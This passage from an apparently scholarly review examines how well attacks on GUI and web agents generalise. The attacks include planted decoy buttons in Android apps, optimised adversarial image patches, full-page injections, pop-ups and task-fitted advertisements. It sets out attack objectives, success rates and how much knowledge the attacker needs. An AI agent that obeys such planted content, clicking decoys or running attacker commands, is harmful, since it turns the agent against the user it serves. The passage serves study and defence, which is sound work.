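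The number of tasks also varied between pairings of agent and model. The appendix gives some percentages to two decimal places, which imply 295 known and 136 unknown tasks for M3A, but 230 and 130 for AppAgent. A 60% share of the benchmark would leave about 246 supported tasks, which matches neither known count, so the exact make-up of the test set is uncertain. Some groups were small. T3A's rates with GPT-4o on original tasks, 68.2% and 63.6%, appear to be 15 and 14 tasks out of 22, in which case one task changes the rate by 4.5 points. An interval around each rate would show how imprecise it is.

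### Opposite results under one average

The small difference between known and unknown tasks is an average over agents that behaved quite differently. The next table gives each agent's dynamic rates, averaged over its backbone models. The last column is the out-of-app rate minus the mean rate for the three supported kinds.

| Agent | Original | Reworded | New in-app | Out-of-app | Out-of-app minus supported |
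|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBot-GPT | 38.6% | 43.7% | 41.9% | 59.1% | +17.7 |
| AutoDroid | 83.7% | 79.5% | 60.0% | 75.5% | +1.1 |
| AppAgent | 82.5% | 58.6% | 59.3% | 67.7% | +0.9 |
| M3A | 82.2% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 81.9% | −3.3 |
| T3A | 73.0% | 69.3% | 59.4% | 54.6% | −12.7 |

Unsupported requests made DroidBot-GPT much easier to mislead and T3A much harder, and these two results largely cancel out. Individual agent-model pairings differ even more. DroidBot-GPT with Gemma clicked the decoy on 33.3% of original tasks and 69.1% of out-of-app tasks. AutoDroid with Qwen clicked it on 98.1% of original tasks, but on 71.2% of new in-app tasks and 85.3% of out-of-app tasks.

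The fall from original to new in-app tasks also appears in only some pairings (9 of 14), and it reaches 27.8 points for AutoDroid with Gemma. M3A was easier to mislead on the new in-app tasks with all three models, by 6 to 11 points. The average is therefore a poor predictor for any particular agent.

Some of the differences on unsupported requests may come from what each agent can do besides clicking. T3A and M3A belong to the AndroidWorld project, and the action set that Rawles and colleagues provide includes reporting a task as infeasible and opening another app. An agent asked to send a text message from a note-taking app can use either action to avoid the decoy. *DroidBot-GPT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that picks from a numbered list of clicks, scrolls and similar actions on the current screen, or types into a text box. The list has no action for reporting that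 a task is impossible. T3A and M3A had lower rates on out-of-app tasks than on supported ones, while DroidBot-GPT had a much higher rate. This fits the explanation that decoys work better when no correct button competes with them, but the agents differ in many other ways. Testing it properly would require running the same agent with and without the extra actions.

An agent that has a way to stop may not use it. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* gave ten models instructions that contradicted themselves or the screen, with no attacker involved. The models succeeded on over 70% of feasible instructions on average but stopped correctly on fewer than 10% of the impossible ones. GPT-5 handled 76.2% of the feasible instructions but stopped on only 1.1% of those that conflicted with the screen. Prompting it to check feasibility first raised that 1.1% to 48.4%. Many of the decoy clicks on out-of-app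 tasks may therefore come from agents that would have clicked something anyway. Running the same requests in the unaltered apps would show how often each agent stops by default.

In an appendix to the study, Li and colleagues report repeating the static test on AppAgent and M3A with eight variants of the phone's display. The rate was higher on out-of-app tasks every time, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the display, ranging from 10 to 25 points for AppAgent and from 0 to 11 points for M3A. In the standard variant, M3A had rates of 83.05% on known tasks and 83.09% on unknown ones, which alone would look like perfect generalisation.

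### Why rates fell in working apps

Dynamic rates were lower than static rates for all four kinds of task, by 6 points for original tasks and by 10 to 13 points for the rest. Li and colleagues examined the cases where the dynamic rate was lower and sorted them by cause.

For agents that read text, 47.3% of these cases came from changes in the position, order or implementation of the added elements once they were in a real app. In another 43.8%, the decoy was still visible to the agent, which chose something else. Network errors, login failures and loading screens accounted for 6.2%. Agents that read screenshots did not recognise the planted content in 63.8% of their cases. In 18.8% they recognised it but still chose a legitimate control, and in 16.8% something went wrong as they carried out the action.

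The dynamic rate was sometimes higher. For AppAgent with Qwen, for example, it went from 76.3% to 84.2% on original tasks. Li and colleagues attribute 64.4% of such increases to simpler screens in the running app, which gave the agent fewer alternatives to the decoy. They attribute the remaining 35.6% to the extra steps, because an agent that begins with a correct action can still click the decoy at a later step. The difference between the two tests' rates therefore reflects both the screens the agent sees and the number of chances it has to go wrong.

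From original to new in-app tasks, the rate falls by 3.7 points in the static test and 8.8 points in the dynamic test. More than half of the dynamic fall therefore appears only when the attack runs inside a working app. This extra fall may have little to do with whether the decoy attracts an agent with an unfamiliar goal, and more to do with what happens to the content or the agent over several real steps. Li and colleagues sort the causes by type of agent, not by kind of task, so their breakdown can't show whether this is the case.

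A third appendix test kept the same tasks but changed the screen. As the researchers added ordinary elements to the interfaces of three apps, the static misleading rate fell. Every dynamic run started from a reset app, but a note-taking app that someone has used for years may hold hundreds of notes. The published rates may therefore be too high for phones in daily use, even on tasks that the attacker foresaw.

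### The missing score on the design tasks

The study does not report how the finished content scored on the design tasks, so it does not measure the generalisation gap. The fall in score from the original to the new in-app tasks does not measure it either, because the original tasks in that comparison are also test tasks.

Li and colleagues report some rates on design tasks, but only for content they had not yet refined. Content that misrepresents the state of the app misled agents in 42.3% of cases on average, content about the route to the goal in 21.4%, and content that makes one control look preferable in 11.7%. These averages include kinds of content that the search would later have rejected for a given app, so subtracting the test rates from them would be meaningless. The same three rates on the test tasks are needed to show whether state content, the most successful kind here, is also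 the kind whose success rate falls least on new tasks, as shared structure predicts.

Without the score on the design tasks, we cannot tell whether the attack's success rate fell by 2 points or 20 on new instructions. The gap could be large, because the design tasks averaged roughly ten per app across 13 apps, and with ten tasks luck alone produced a gap of 29 points in the earlier calculation, though the candidates here were probably less independent. Even a large gap would not invalidate the test rates, since 67% on held-out instructions is high whatever the content scored during design.

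With Qwen as the backbone model, refined content had a higher static misleading rate than unrefined content for all five agents, by between 4.1 and 17.9 points. T3A had the largest gain, from 54.2% to 72.1%. Li and colleagues do not report these gains separately for each kind of task. If refinement mainly fitted the content to the design requests, it should help less on out-of-app tasks, where the attacker had no examples. Equal gains would suggest that it improved the content in general.

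The search produced separate content for each app, so the study contains no test on an unseen app. That is reasonable for this attacker, since a developer who publishes an altered app knows which app it is, but the results cannot show whether a decoy built for a calendar would work in a music player. They also cannot show whether a decoy transfers between models, because the search ran anew for each backbone model. Newer models may ignore decoys that fool GPT-4o, as some did with the pop-ups in *ANGLER*, so the high rates for GPT-4o and two light models may not carry over to them.

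### More reasoning and more clicks

Li and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps a model resist the decoy. They ran AutoDroid with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite at four levels of reasoning effort and grouped the tasks by their two-way labels. The dynamic misleading rates rose with effort.

| Reasoning effort | Known tasks | Unknown (out-of-app) tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 43.3% | 46.3% |
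| Low | 56.7% | 65.5% |
| Medium | 72.1% | 81.4% |
| High | 79.1% | 81.4% |

The rise is about 35 points for both groups. Unsupported requests have the higher rate at every effort level, by 2 to 9 points, and their rate stops rising after medium effort. Static rates followed the same overall pattern. The scoring rule may exaggerate the increase. If all known tasks were equally susceptible and the runs independent, the two-out-of-three rule would turn a still large rise from about 46% to 71% per run into the published rise from 43.3% to 79.1%.

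Li and colleagues cautiously suggest that longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to work the planted content into its thinking, treat it as evidence about the task, and build on it in later steps. The number of reasoning tokens they recorded did rise with the setting, but this shows only that the model reasoned more, not what it did with the planted content. A model that reasons longer might instead examine more of the screen and notice content it would otherwise have skipped. It might also follow whatever instructions it finds more competently, in which case the same skill that helps with ordinary tasks would make the decoy more effective.

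One way to separate these explanations is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and let it continue several times from the same point. If the planted content gains influence step by step, the continuations should agree more as the stopping point moves later. Jia and colleagues did this with agents that call software tools. In a set of banking tasks, reading an injected instruction did not fully determine whether a Qwen3-8B agent complied with it. The first 30% of the agent's reasoning settled 36% of the remaining variation in compliance, the first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%. So the decision forms gradually, as Li and colleagues' explanation requires.

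More reasoning does not always help the attacker, however. In the same experiments, turning reasoning on made Qwen3 less likely to comply, but made Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) kept the attacking model fixed and varied only the effort of the model under attack. On one benchmark of tool-calling agents, the overall success rate of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra fell slightly, from 19.4% at low effort to 17.6% at high effort. The increase that Li and colleagues found may therefore be specific to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, or to AutoDroid, which explores each app before its first task and so has already visited the screens where the decoy appears.

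## Optimised images, tested on unseen prompts, layouts and pages

The decoys that Li and colleagues built into Android apps were text and buttons, and the instructions varied much more than the screens around them. Agents also encounter images posted on websites while following new instructions, but the page around an image differs from one visit to the next. Four studies have tested photographs, backgrounds and whole pages whose pixels a program has altered so that an agent does what the attacker wants while a person notices little or nothing. The program works from a list of prompts and screens, so the researchers know which ones were used to design the attack and can test unseen prompts and unseen screens separately.

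### One image for many screens

To make such an image, the attacker needs white-box access to the agent's backbone model or a similar one. A program can then calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of the output the attacker wants, and adjust the pixels to raise it. An attacker who wants the image to work in many situations minimises an average over $n$ pairs of prompt and screen:

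$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(p_i,\ s_i+\delta),\ y_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is a prompt, $s_i$ is a screen, and $s_i+\delta$ is that screen with the pixel changes $\delta$ added where the image appears. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker can make without attracting attention. The model $f$ assigns a probability to the target output $y_i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1.

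A small example shows why the average helps. Suppose change A gives the wanted output a probability of 90% on one screen and 1% on eleven others, while change B gives it 60% on all twelve. An attacker who optimises on the first screen alone ends up with A, which has a loss of 0.11 there against 0.51 for B. An attacker who optimises the average over all twelve screens ends up with B, because A's average loss is 4.23 and B's is still 0.51. B also does far better than A on a thirteenth screen, provided it resembles the other twelve.

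That proviso matters a great deal in these studies. The average over the design pairs estimates the average over the population they came from. Adding pairs improves the estimate and reduces the role of luck in selection. But if the image sits in the middle of every design screen, the formula does not favour changes that also work when the image is in a corner.

### New instructions

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used an optimised image, which they call a malicious image patch, to attack agents that operate a Windows desktop. The image was either the middle of the desktop background or the first post in a social media feed, and it filled about a seventh of the screen. They sampled 12 prompts for design and 12 for testing, and each set had one prompt from each of 12 kinds of application or setting. They also made 12 design screens and 12 test screens for each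 location. The test desktops had icons in different places, and the test feeds had different posts after the image.

Aichberger and colleagues optimised images to make the model output one of two texts, one that opened a website and one that filled up the computer's memory. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the attacker's text exactly. They first optimised images on a single pair of prompt and screen, then on all 144 combinations of the design prompts and design screens. The table averages the success rates for the two texts, with the model sampling at temperature 1, so it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.

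| Tested on | Desktop, 1 design pair | Desktop, 144 pairs | Feed, 1 design pair | Feed, 144 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design prompts and screens | 100% | 93% | 100% | 91% |
| New prompts, design screens | 49.5% | 94% | 38.5% | 89% |
| Design prompts, new screens | 0% | 90% | 0% | 80.5% |
| New prompts and new screens | Not reported | 89.5% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The images designed on one pair still worked in a third to two thirds of runs with new prompts. They never worked on a new screen, even though the new desktops differed only in where the icons were. A claim that such an image "generalises" is therefore incomplete unless it distinguishes new prompts from new layouts.

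Optimising on 144 pairs nearly closed both gaps. New prompts then made almost no difference, while new screens lowered the success rate by about 3 points on the desktop and 10 in the feed. One plausible reason is that a new prompt changes less of the model's input than a new screen does. The prompt is a sentence or two in a text input of roughly 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, whereas a new screen changes both the screenshot and the text list of screen elements that the agent's software supplies with it.

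The held-out prompts were also fairly easy. Two of the 12 closely resemble design prompts, with one asking for a timer of a different length and the other for the number of days between a different pair of dates. The others are mostly new goals in familiar applications. Loss of fit weakens a lure written around one request, but it has little effect here because the image does not imitate a step towards the user's goal.

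At temperature 0, where the model always takes its likeliest token, the images designed on 144 pairs scored 99% or 100% in every row. These scores cannot show a gap between seen and unseen inputs, because the output stays the same as long as each correct token remains the likeliest. If the probability of each correct token falls from 99.8% to 99%, the chance of sampling a 33-token text without error falls from 94% to 72%, but the output at temperature 0 does not change. The higher temperature is therefore more informative, though every rate in the table rests on only two images.

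Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *EnvInjection* (cited in later papers as WebInject), gave the attacker control of a whole web page. Their objective sums the loss over sets of prompts, monitors and invented action histories, which stand for what the agent did before it reached the page. They attacked 712 pages, 212 of them real and the rest written by a language model. They generated ten prompts for each page and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the exact point the attacker had chosen.

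With the design prompts, attack success ranged from 92.9% to 99.9% across five models and ten sets of pages. When Wang and colleagues had a language model reword the prompts, it ranged from 87.1% to 95.9%. The average over all 50 combinations fell from 97.2% to 92.2%. This is a small but proper generalisation gap, though it covers only reworded instructions, the least demanding test of generalisation. No test used a new goal on the same page, and every test used the page on which the attacker had designed the image. It is also unclear how many prompts each design covered, because the objective sums over a set of prompts, while the description of the evaluation has the attacker optimise for one page, one prompt and one action.

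The action histories in that study were all new at test time, so the 97.2% already reflects one kind of unfamiliar input. However, Wang and colleagues built both the design and test histories by picking three to five actions at random. A real agent's history would be more orderly and would relate to the user's prompt.

WebMirage, the attack in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, aims to make the agent choose the attacker's item from several that would all satisfy the user, such as one of four suitable carpets. A run counts as successful if the browser actually clicks that item. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent completed on the clean page by choosing an item other than the attacker's.

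The researchers wrote separate sets of requests for design and testing, then reworded each test request 30 times. The attack succeeded on 94.1% of the original test requests and 89.8% of the reworded ones. Neither version was used to design the attack, so the 4.3-point fall does not show that unfamiliar wording weakens it. The fall may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, since each had to work on a clean page in its original wording but the rewordings did not have to pass that test. The study reports no success rate on the design requests, so the gap between known and new requests is unknown.

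In the same study, agents picked the attacker's item in 1.8% to 3.0% of cases, depending on the agent, when it was visible but irrelevant to the request. WebMirage works on new requests that the item could satisfy, and a low rate on unrelated ones is a sign of precision, because an item that agents chose for no reason would soon look suspicious. The same rate would have been a failure for the images in Aichberger and colleagues' study, which worked on requests that had nothing to do with them.

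### New neighbours and new positions

Aichberger and colleagues changed what surrounded the image but kept it in the same place. On a shopping site, the order of results changes between visits, so the same photograph can appear in another row beside other products. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, varied both the image's position and its surroundings. They built simulated pages for six Chinese and American websites, two each for shopping, social media and music, and filled them with real content. Each site had 1,200 test cases, which shared no images or instructions with the data used to design the attack. They counted the attack as successful if the agent's output exactly matched a command to open the attacker's address.

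The Chameleon paper compares three ways of making the image. The first, labelled PGD after a standard optimisation method, ignores the surrounding page. The second is the paper's version of the malicious image patch, designed on 12 handmade screens. The third is the paper's own attack, Chameleon, designed on many simulated pages in which the image's position and neighbours keep changing. It also trains the image to hold the model's attention. The figures are averages over the six sites.

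| Backbone model | No surrounding page | 12 hand-made screens | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 5.26% | 6.81% | 32.60% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 3.94% | 5.81% | 26.22% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.61% | 8.64% | 16.62% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.42% | 11.10% | 50.07% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing pages defeat the earlier attacks. Their study found low success rates for these attacks, but it did not measure how far the rates fell. The high rates come from earlier papers, which used different models, target outputs and images. Attributing the drop to changing pages would require testing the same images with the same four models on the screens they were designed for. The 12-screen image might reach 90% there, as it did for Aichberger and colleagues, or it might do poorly with these models even on those screens.

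The test pages also favour Chameleon, because they come from the same simulator as its design pages. They show new products and posts, but use the same page template and the same way of filling it. The hand-made screens may also have differed from the test pages in ways unrelated to position.

Removing one part of Chameleon at a time gives better evidence for the value of varied screens. Without the attention component, Chameleon uses the plain objective, much like the 12-screen method, but keeps the full supply of simulated pages. This version reached 28.04% on OS-Atlas and 42.62% on LLaVA, compared with 6.81% and 11.10% for the 12 hand-made screens. With the attention component but only 100 hand-collected screenshots, the rates were 16.68% and 34.03%. Most of Chameleon's advantage over the older method therefore seems to come from the number and variety of screens, as one would expect from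 the formula.

Even then, the attack failed in at least half of the cases on three of the four models, and in almost exactly half on the fourth. Results also varied by site, though the attacker prepared separately for each one. With UI-TARS, Chameleon succeeded in 8.1% of cases on QQ Music and 41.6% on Bilibili. The study did not test images designed for one site on another.

WebMirage also averages over positions and neighbours during design, and it accounts for the fact that many agents choose items by label. An agent may answer "click item 3", but on the next visit the same photograph may be item 5. An image that pushes the model towards "item 3" would then promote a competitor. The target $y_i$ in the formula has an index because the output the attacker wants depends on the page.

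The study's main result, an average success rate of 91.9% across four agent configurations, was measured on page compositions that the attacker had used to design the attack, but with new requests and histories. A separate test moved the item to another place on the page or changed the items competing with it. The next table shows the results averaged over five backbone models and includes Chameleon, adapted to the same goal, for comparison.

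| Kind of site | WebMirage, design compositions | WebMirage, new compositions | Chameleon, design compositions | Chameleon, new compositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 93.8% | 91.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Accommodation | 94.4% | 91.0% | 18.6% | 9.0% |
| Home services | 74.0% | 67.8% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| Tutoring | 91.2% | 87.6% | 18.4% | 8.2% |

WebMirage's success rate fell by 3 to 6 percentage points on new compositions. Chameleon's fell by 6 to 12 points, which was more than half of its successes in every case. An attack with a low success rate cannot have a large gap in percentage points, so both rates should appear beside any gap.

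Chameleon's low rates on its design compositions also call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues built it to produce a web address, which stays the same wherever the image appears. For this comparison, the WebMirage researchers replaced the address with a fixed item label, which becomes wrong when the items are renumbered. The table is a fair test of that adapted version, but weaker evidence about Chameleon as its designers used it.

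Because a "new composition" could differ by as little as one neighbour, the researchers ran a tighter test on 420 retail tasks, each with exactly four suitable items on the page. With the attacker's item in its usual place, attack success fell from 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour to 91.4% with three. With the neighbours fixed, it fell from 96.8% with no change of position to 85.6% with three. When both changed, it was 80.0% after three changes of position, averaged over the different numbers of unfamiliar neighbours. The two effects roughly add up, and position has the larger effect. Success with three new neighbours and three changes of position is probably somewhat below 80%, because the average includes milder cases.

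That is a much larger loss than the 3 points for retail in the table. Both results come from the same attack on the same kind of site, but the tests differ in how much the new pages depart from the old ones. A single rate for "unseen pages" is hard to interpret unless the study also describes how the pages differ.

These tests also left the rest of the page unchanged. WebMirage swaps items only between places of similar size and function, so a product photograph moves within the product grid and never becomes a banner. The results are evidence that the attacks work on rearranged versions of a page the attacker has studied. None of the four studies tested a redesigned page or a page on another site.

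### Changes between the page and the model

An agent rarely receives the page as the site sent it. In Aichberger and colleagues' test, a program called a screen parser draws numbered boxes on the screenshot and describes each element in words. They designed their images with one parser and then tested the same images with another. With new prompts and new screens at temperature 1, the success rate fell from 75–90% to 24–71%. They call this successful transfer, and the images did work with more than one parser, but the average success rate fell by about half. Even with the same instruction on the same desktop, the result would depend on the parser, which the user never sees.

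The monitor can also matter, because its colour profile changes pixel values between the page and the screenshot. Wang and colleagues found that images optimised directly on screenshots scored 0% when placed in the page. Their own attack models this conversion. Its success rate fell slightly as they added monitors to the design set, partly because the altered region had to fit on the smallest screen. They tested only monitors from that set. An unfamiliar monitor would have been the most interesting held-out condition, because the attacks that ignored the conversion failed completely.

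Websites often compress uploaded images, which is another change the attack may not be designed for. WebMirage replaced the images inside its own browser and uploaded nothing, to avoid exposing real users. In a separate test of compression as a defence, the attack's success rate fell from 91.9% to 75.2%. The success rates on public sites therefore leave out the effect of the sites' own compression, and might be lower after a real upload.

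The step at which an agent encounters an image can also be new. An agent usually encounters an image after several steps, when its input includes a record of its earlier actions. Aichberger and colleagues gave an agent a new prompt that required it to open a browser and find the social media site, then placed the images on the screen once it had arrived. At temperature 0, the image that filled the memory succeeded on 100% of the screens used to design it and 67% of new screens. The image that opened a website succeeded on 61% and 42%, respectively. All four rates had been 100% when the agent encountered the same images at the first step, with new prompts.

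These figures exclude runs in which the agent never reached the site, as Chen and colleagues' rates do for Android. At temperature 1, the agent failed to reach it in four of five runs, so the published success rates of 38% to 72% at that setting apparently come from the one remaining run. The attack's overall chance of success on this task would be far lower.

### Other models, including closed ones

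All four studies tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models, released between 2023 and early 2025, range from a Phi model with about 4 billion parameters to a Llama model with 90 billion. How far the results apply to other models depends on how well the attacks transfer to them.

Aichberger and colleagues optimised one image on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision at once. It succeeded in at least 91% of runs on each version, both with the prompts and screens used to optimise it and with new ones. It never succeeded on a fourth version, the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, even with the original prompts and screens. The instruction-tuned version of that model was among the three. The paper's impact statement describes the images as generalising to different models, but this result supports that only for the models used in the optimisation.

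WebMirage's images transferred better between related models. An image designed on one model succeeded in 81.2% to 93.5% of cases on a later version or close variant, and in 4.5% to 23.8% on models from other families. Chameleon's images transferred moderately among three models derived from Qwen2-VL (14.1% and 19.2% in two of the pairings), and never to or from LLaVA. The kind of target may explain part of the difference between the studies. A weak effect on a model can be enough to change which of four similar carpets it chooses, but not enough to make it write a particular program of several dozen tokens.

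*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) goes further and calls perturbations of this kind inapplicable to commercial black-box systems, because they require access to the model's gradients. An attacker can instead design them on open models and hope they also fool closed ones, which now works for image description. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across five closed models (three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash), with 1,000 image pairs tested on each. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described elephants when shown an altered photograph of a pizza. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that even a screenshot of its altered pictures could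 mislead a reverse image search, which is relevant to agents that see everything through screenshots.

Closed models do misread images that an attacker designed using other models, but a 66.7% success rate at changing descriptions does not measure how often an agent would click the wrong thing. The WebMirage study included an older attack, VWA-Adv, which aims to change what the model writes about an image and relies on that to change its action. On open models with white-box access, it produced the attacker's click in only 9% to 16% of cases, depending on the agent, when tested on the compositions used to design the attack. On new compositions, the rate was between 0% and 5.5%.

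These studies do not show how an agent running on a closed model from 2026 would respond to such an image, on familiar or new pages. Wang and colleagues explain that good transfer usually requires optimising against several open models at once, which they lacked the computing power to try.

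## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows about the task

Text usually has to seem relevant to the user's request, whereas an optimised image can work without any visible connection to it. In WASP, content that named the request diverted agents more often than content that did not. Other experiments vary the attacker's knowledge directly by comparing text written from the user's actual request with text written from a guess or without any information about the request.

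### The real request, a guess or a false alarm

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew false pop-ups on agents' screens and counted how often the agents clicked them. The experiments used 50 easy desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 easy web tasks from the VisualWebArena benchmark. Some agents received plain screenshots, while others received screenshots with numbered labels and the accessibility tree. The five backbone models were 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

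By default, the attacker knew the user's instruction, the pop-up's position and the kind of agent. A language model shortened the instruction to a few words for the pop-up's headline. Averaged over all models and settings, agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where it appeared. The researchers then changed the headline, using GPT-4-Turbo for OSWorld and GPT-4o for VisualWebArena. The last row of the table comes from a separate check with empty pop-ups.

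| Pop-up text | OSWorld, plain screenshots | OSWorld, labels and text | VisualWebArena, labels and text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% | 82.4% |
| Guess from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% | 32.1% |
| False virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% | 49.8% |
| None | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

When the attacker had to guess what the user wanted, the mean fell from 82.4% to 32.1%, which the study reports as a relative fall of 61%. The relative fall ranged from 42% for the plain-screenshot agent to 87% on VisualWebArena, where both the model and the tasks were different.

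The virus alert has nothing to do with the user's request, yet on OSWorld it drew more clicks than the guesses. With the plain-screenshot agent, it did almost as well as the real request. The 61% fall therefore reflects the loss from relying on a guess, which can be larger than the loss from not knowing the request. An attacker who used the better of the two uninformed texts in each setting would have averaged 52.1%, a relative fall of 37%. However, the attacker would have to know in advance which text to use.

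A guess can also be right. If a share $q$ of the guesses match the request, and the pop-up succeeds at rate $s_m$ when they match and $s_n$ when they do not, the overall rate is

$$S = q\,s_m + (1-q)\,s_n$$

Suppose a correct guess works as well as the real request, so that $s_m$ is 82.4%. The observed 32.1% could then mean that 39% of guesses were right and wrong ones never worked, or that 19% were right and wrong ones worked a fifth of the time. The study reports neither $q$ nor $s_n$, and $s_n$ is the rate that applies when the attacker fails to foresee the request. A researcher could measure $s_n$ by showing each agent a pop-up written for someone else's task.

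Counting clicks per step may also exaggerate the fall. Pop-ups appeared at nearly every step, so an agent that rarely clicks one may still do so at some point in a task. In one of the study's tests of a defence, the agent clicked a pop-up on 5.9% of steps, but at least once in 32% of tasks. A relative fall of 61% per step could therefore be a much smaller fall per task.

Zhang, Yu and Yang conclude that the attacker needs little information besides the request, and their results for agents with labelled screenshots support this. When the attacker did not know the agent's labelling system, the click rate fell from 96.1% to 91.8% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 49.3% on VisualWebArena. When the attacker also left out the pop-up's position, the rates were 72.8% and 58.4%. For the agent with plain screenshots, however, leaving out the position cut the rate from 93.3% to 11.3%. The researchers attribute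 this to the agent's difficulty in locating the pop-up, so the drop reflects a lack of skill more than resistance to the attack.

Knowing the user's full request helps an attacker less on some tasks. Zhang, Yu and Yang found that agents were hard to divert when the user wanted information that the page already showed, because a pop-up that restates the question does not supply the answer.

### Changing the fit and little else

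A guess, a summary and a virus alert differ in tone as well as in relevance to the user's task. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, came closer to changing relevance alone. They edited content that referred to the task in general terms so that it named what the user had asked about, changing at most 20% of the text. They counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link.

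The experiment used two tasks, one on a copy of Google Calendar and one on a copy of the food-delivery site DoorDash. Each task had 35 versions of the content, each tested on six models. Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on the calendar task and from 14 to 35 out of 210 on the food-delivery task. The change varied by model and task. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0 to 11 successes out of 35 on the food-delivery task, while GPT-5 stayed at 0 there and went from 1 to 2 on the calendar task. DeepSeek-R1 went from 3 to 15 on the calendar task but from 8 to 7 on the food-delivery task.

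This is good evidence that an attack's fit to the task can matter, but two tasks are too few to show how often it does. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the tasks. They call them the two most vulnerable in the benchmark, but the starting rates of 3.3% and 6.7% are far below the benchmark's average of 25%.

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who buys an advertisement and doesn't know what any visitor wants. In the optimised version of the attack, a model looks at a site's homepage, lists several things a visitor might want to do, and works them into the advertisement. This raised the rate at which Claude 3.7 clicked the advertisement from 37.9% to 63.9% when it read only the accessibility tree, and from 66.7% to 77.3% when it also saw the screen. GPT-4o, which was already easier to mislead, gained 6 points and 1 point respectively. The guesses may not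 account for all of the increase, because the model also rewrote the text, and the study did not test a rewrite without guesses.

The unoptimised advertisement presented the click as necessary for whatever the agent was doing, without guessing the user's request. On the same 72 VisualWebArena tasks that the pop-up study used, GPT-4o clicked it in 93.5% of cases, against 4.2% for an advertisement modelled on the pop-ups that included a guess. With Claude 3.7, the rates were 66.7% and 3.2%. An ordinary coffee advertisement drew no clicks. Text can therefore suit an agent's situation without suiting any particular request, and in this test such text drew far more clicks than text based on a guess at the request.

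*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "task-aligned injection" for content presented as help with the user's task. It reports success rates of 80% to 100% across different attacker goals. These rates are for aligned content only, so they do not show how much the alignment contributed.

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an attack on mobile agents, also fits its content to the context. (It is unrelated to the attack of the same name that uses advertising slots.) A program turned 96 screenshots from ten popular apps into 1,111 test screens, each with the attacker's text in a place where users can post. Each test consisted of one screen and one action. Five models took the attacker's intended action on 23.0% to 30.2% of these screens.

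The program also wrote the user's requests, which had to be ambiguous enough that at least three regions of the screen, including those available to the attacker, were plausible places to tap. An agent that picked one of three regions at random would tap any given one a third of the time. Some of the attacks that aimed for a tap may therefore have succeeded without influencing the agent. Guo and colleagues did not run the agents on the unaltered screens to check.

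Replacing the fitted text with a fixed template lowered the attack success rate from 33% to 21% for GPT-4o-mini and from 24% to 10% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The experiment does not isolate task fit, because the template version also skipped a quality check, used a different and larger set of samples, and read like a system banner. In a rougher comparison on three shared apps, hand-written content from the Android study by Liu, Ye and colleagues had success rates 5 to 21 points higher than the fitted content, though the two sets used different screens.

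### Appearance and meaning in EVA

In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a pop-up's wording, which can fit a request, with that of its size and colour, which cannot. On 100 tasks, they kept the text the same and varied the pop-up's size, position and text colour in 18 combinations. The share of runs in which the agent clicked the attacker's button stayed between 13.3% and 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and between 28.3% and 40.0% for GPT-4-Vision-Preview. When they fixed the appearance and improved the text instead, the share rose from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4-Vision-Preview.

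The comparison favours text, because a search with feedback improved the wording while the appearance took only preset values. The fixed text was also weak, and a more noticeable design might have added more to persuasive text. Size mattered much more in *AdInject*, where halving the advertisement cut GPT-4o's click rate from 94.0% to 38.0%, than in the study by Zhang, Yu and Yang, where halving the pop-ups caused a drop of at most 6 points. Meaning may well matter more than appearance when an agent can easily read a pop-up, but appearance helps determine whether the agent can read it.

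The main experiment used 252 tasks, 63 each on static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube. The tasks are less varied than one might expect from their number, because Lu and colleagues adapted the shopping tasks from an existing benchmark and converted them for the other sites. For example, adding a product to a basket became starring an email.

EVA works in two phases. During the search, a program with access to the user's task revises a pop-up's text until the pop-up succeeds, and condenses the successful revisions into general and site-specific rules. During the attack, the program can identify the site but has no access to the user's task, and it writes new text from the rules. The next table compares this new text with the text the search started from and with the pop-up study's method of guessing the user's request. Each figure is an average over the four sites.

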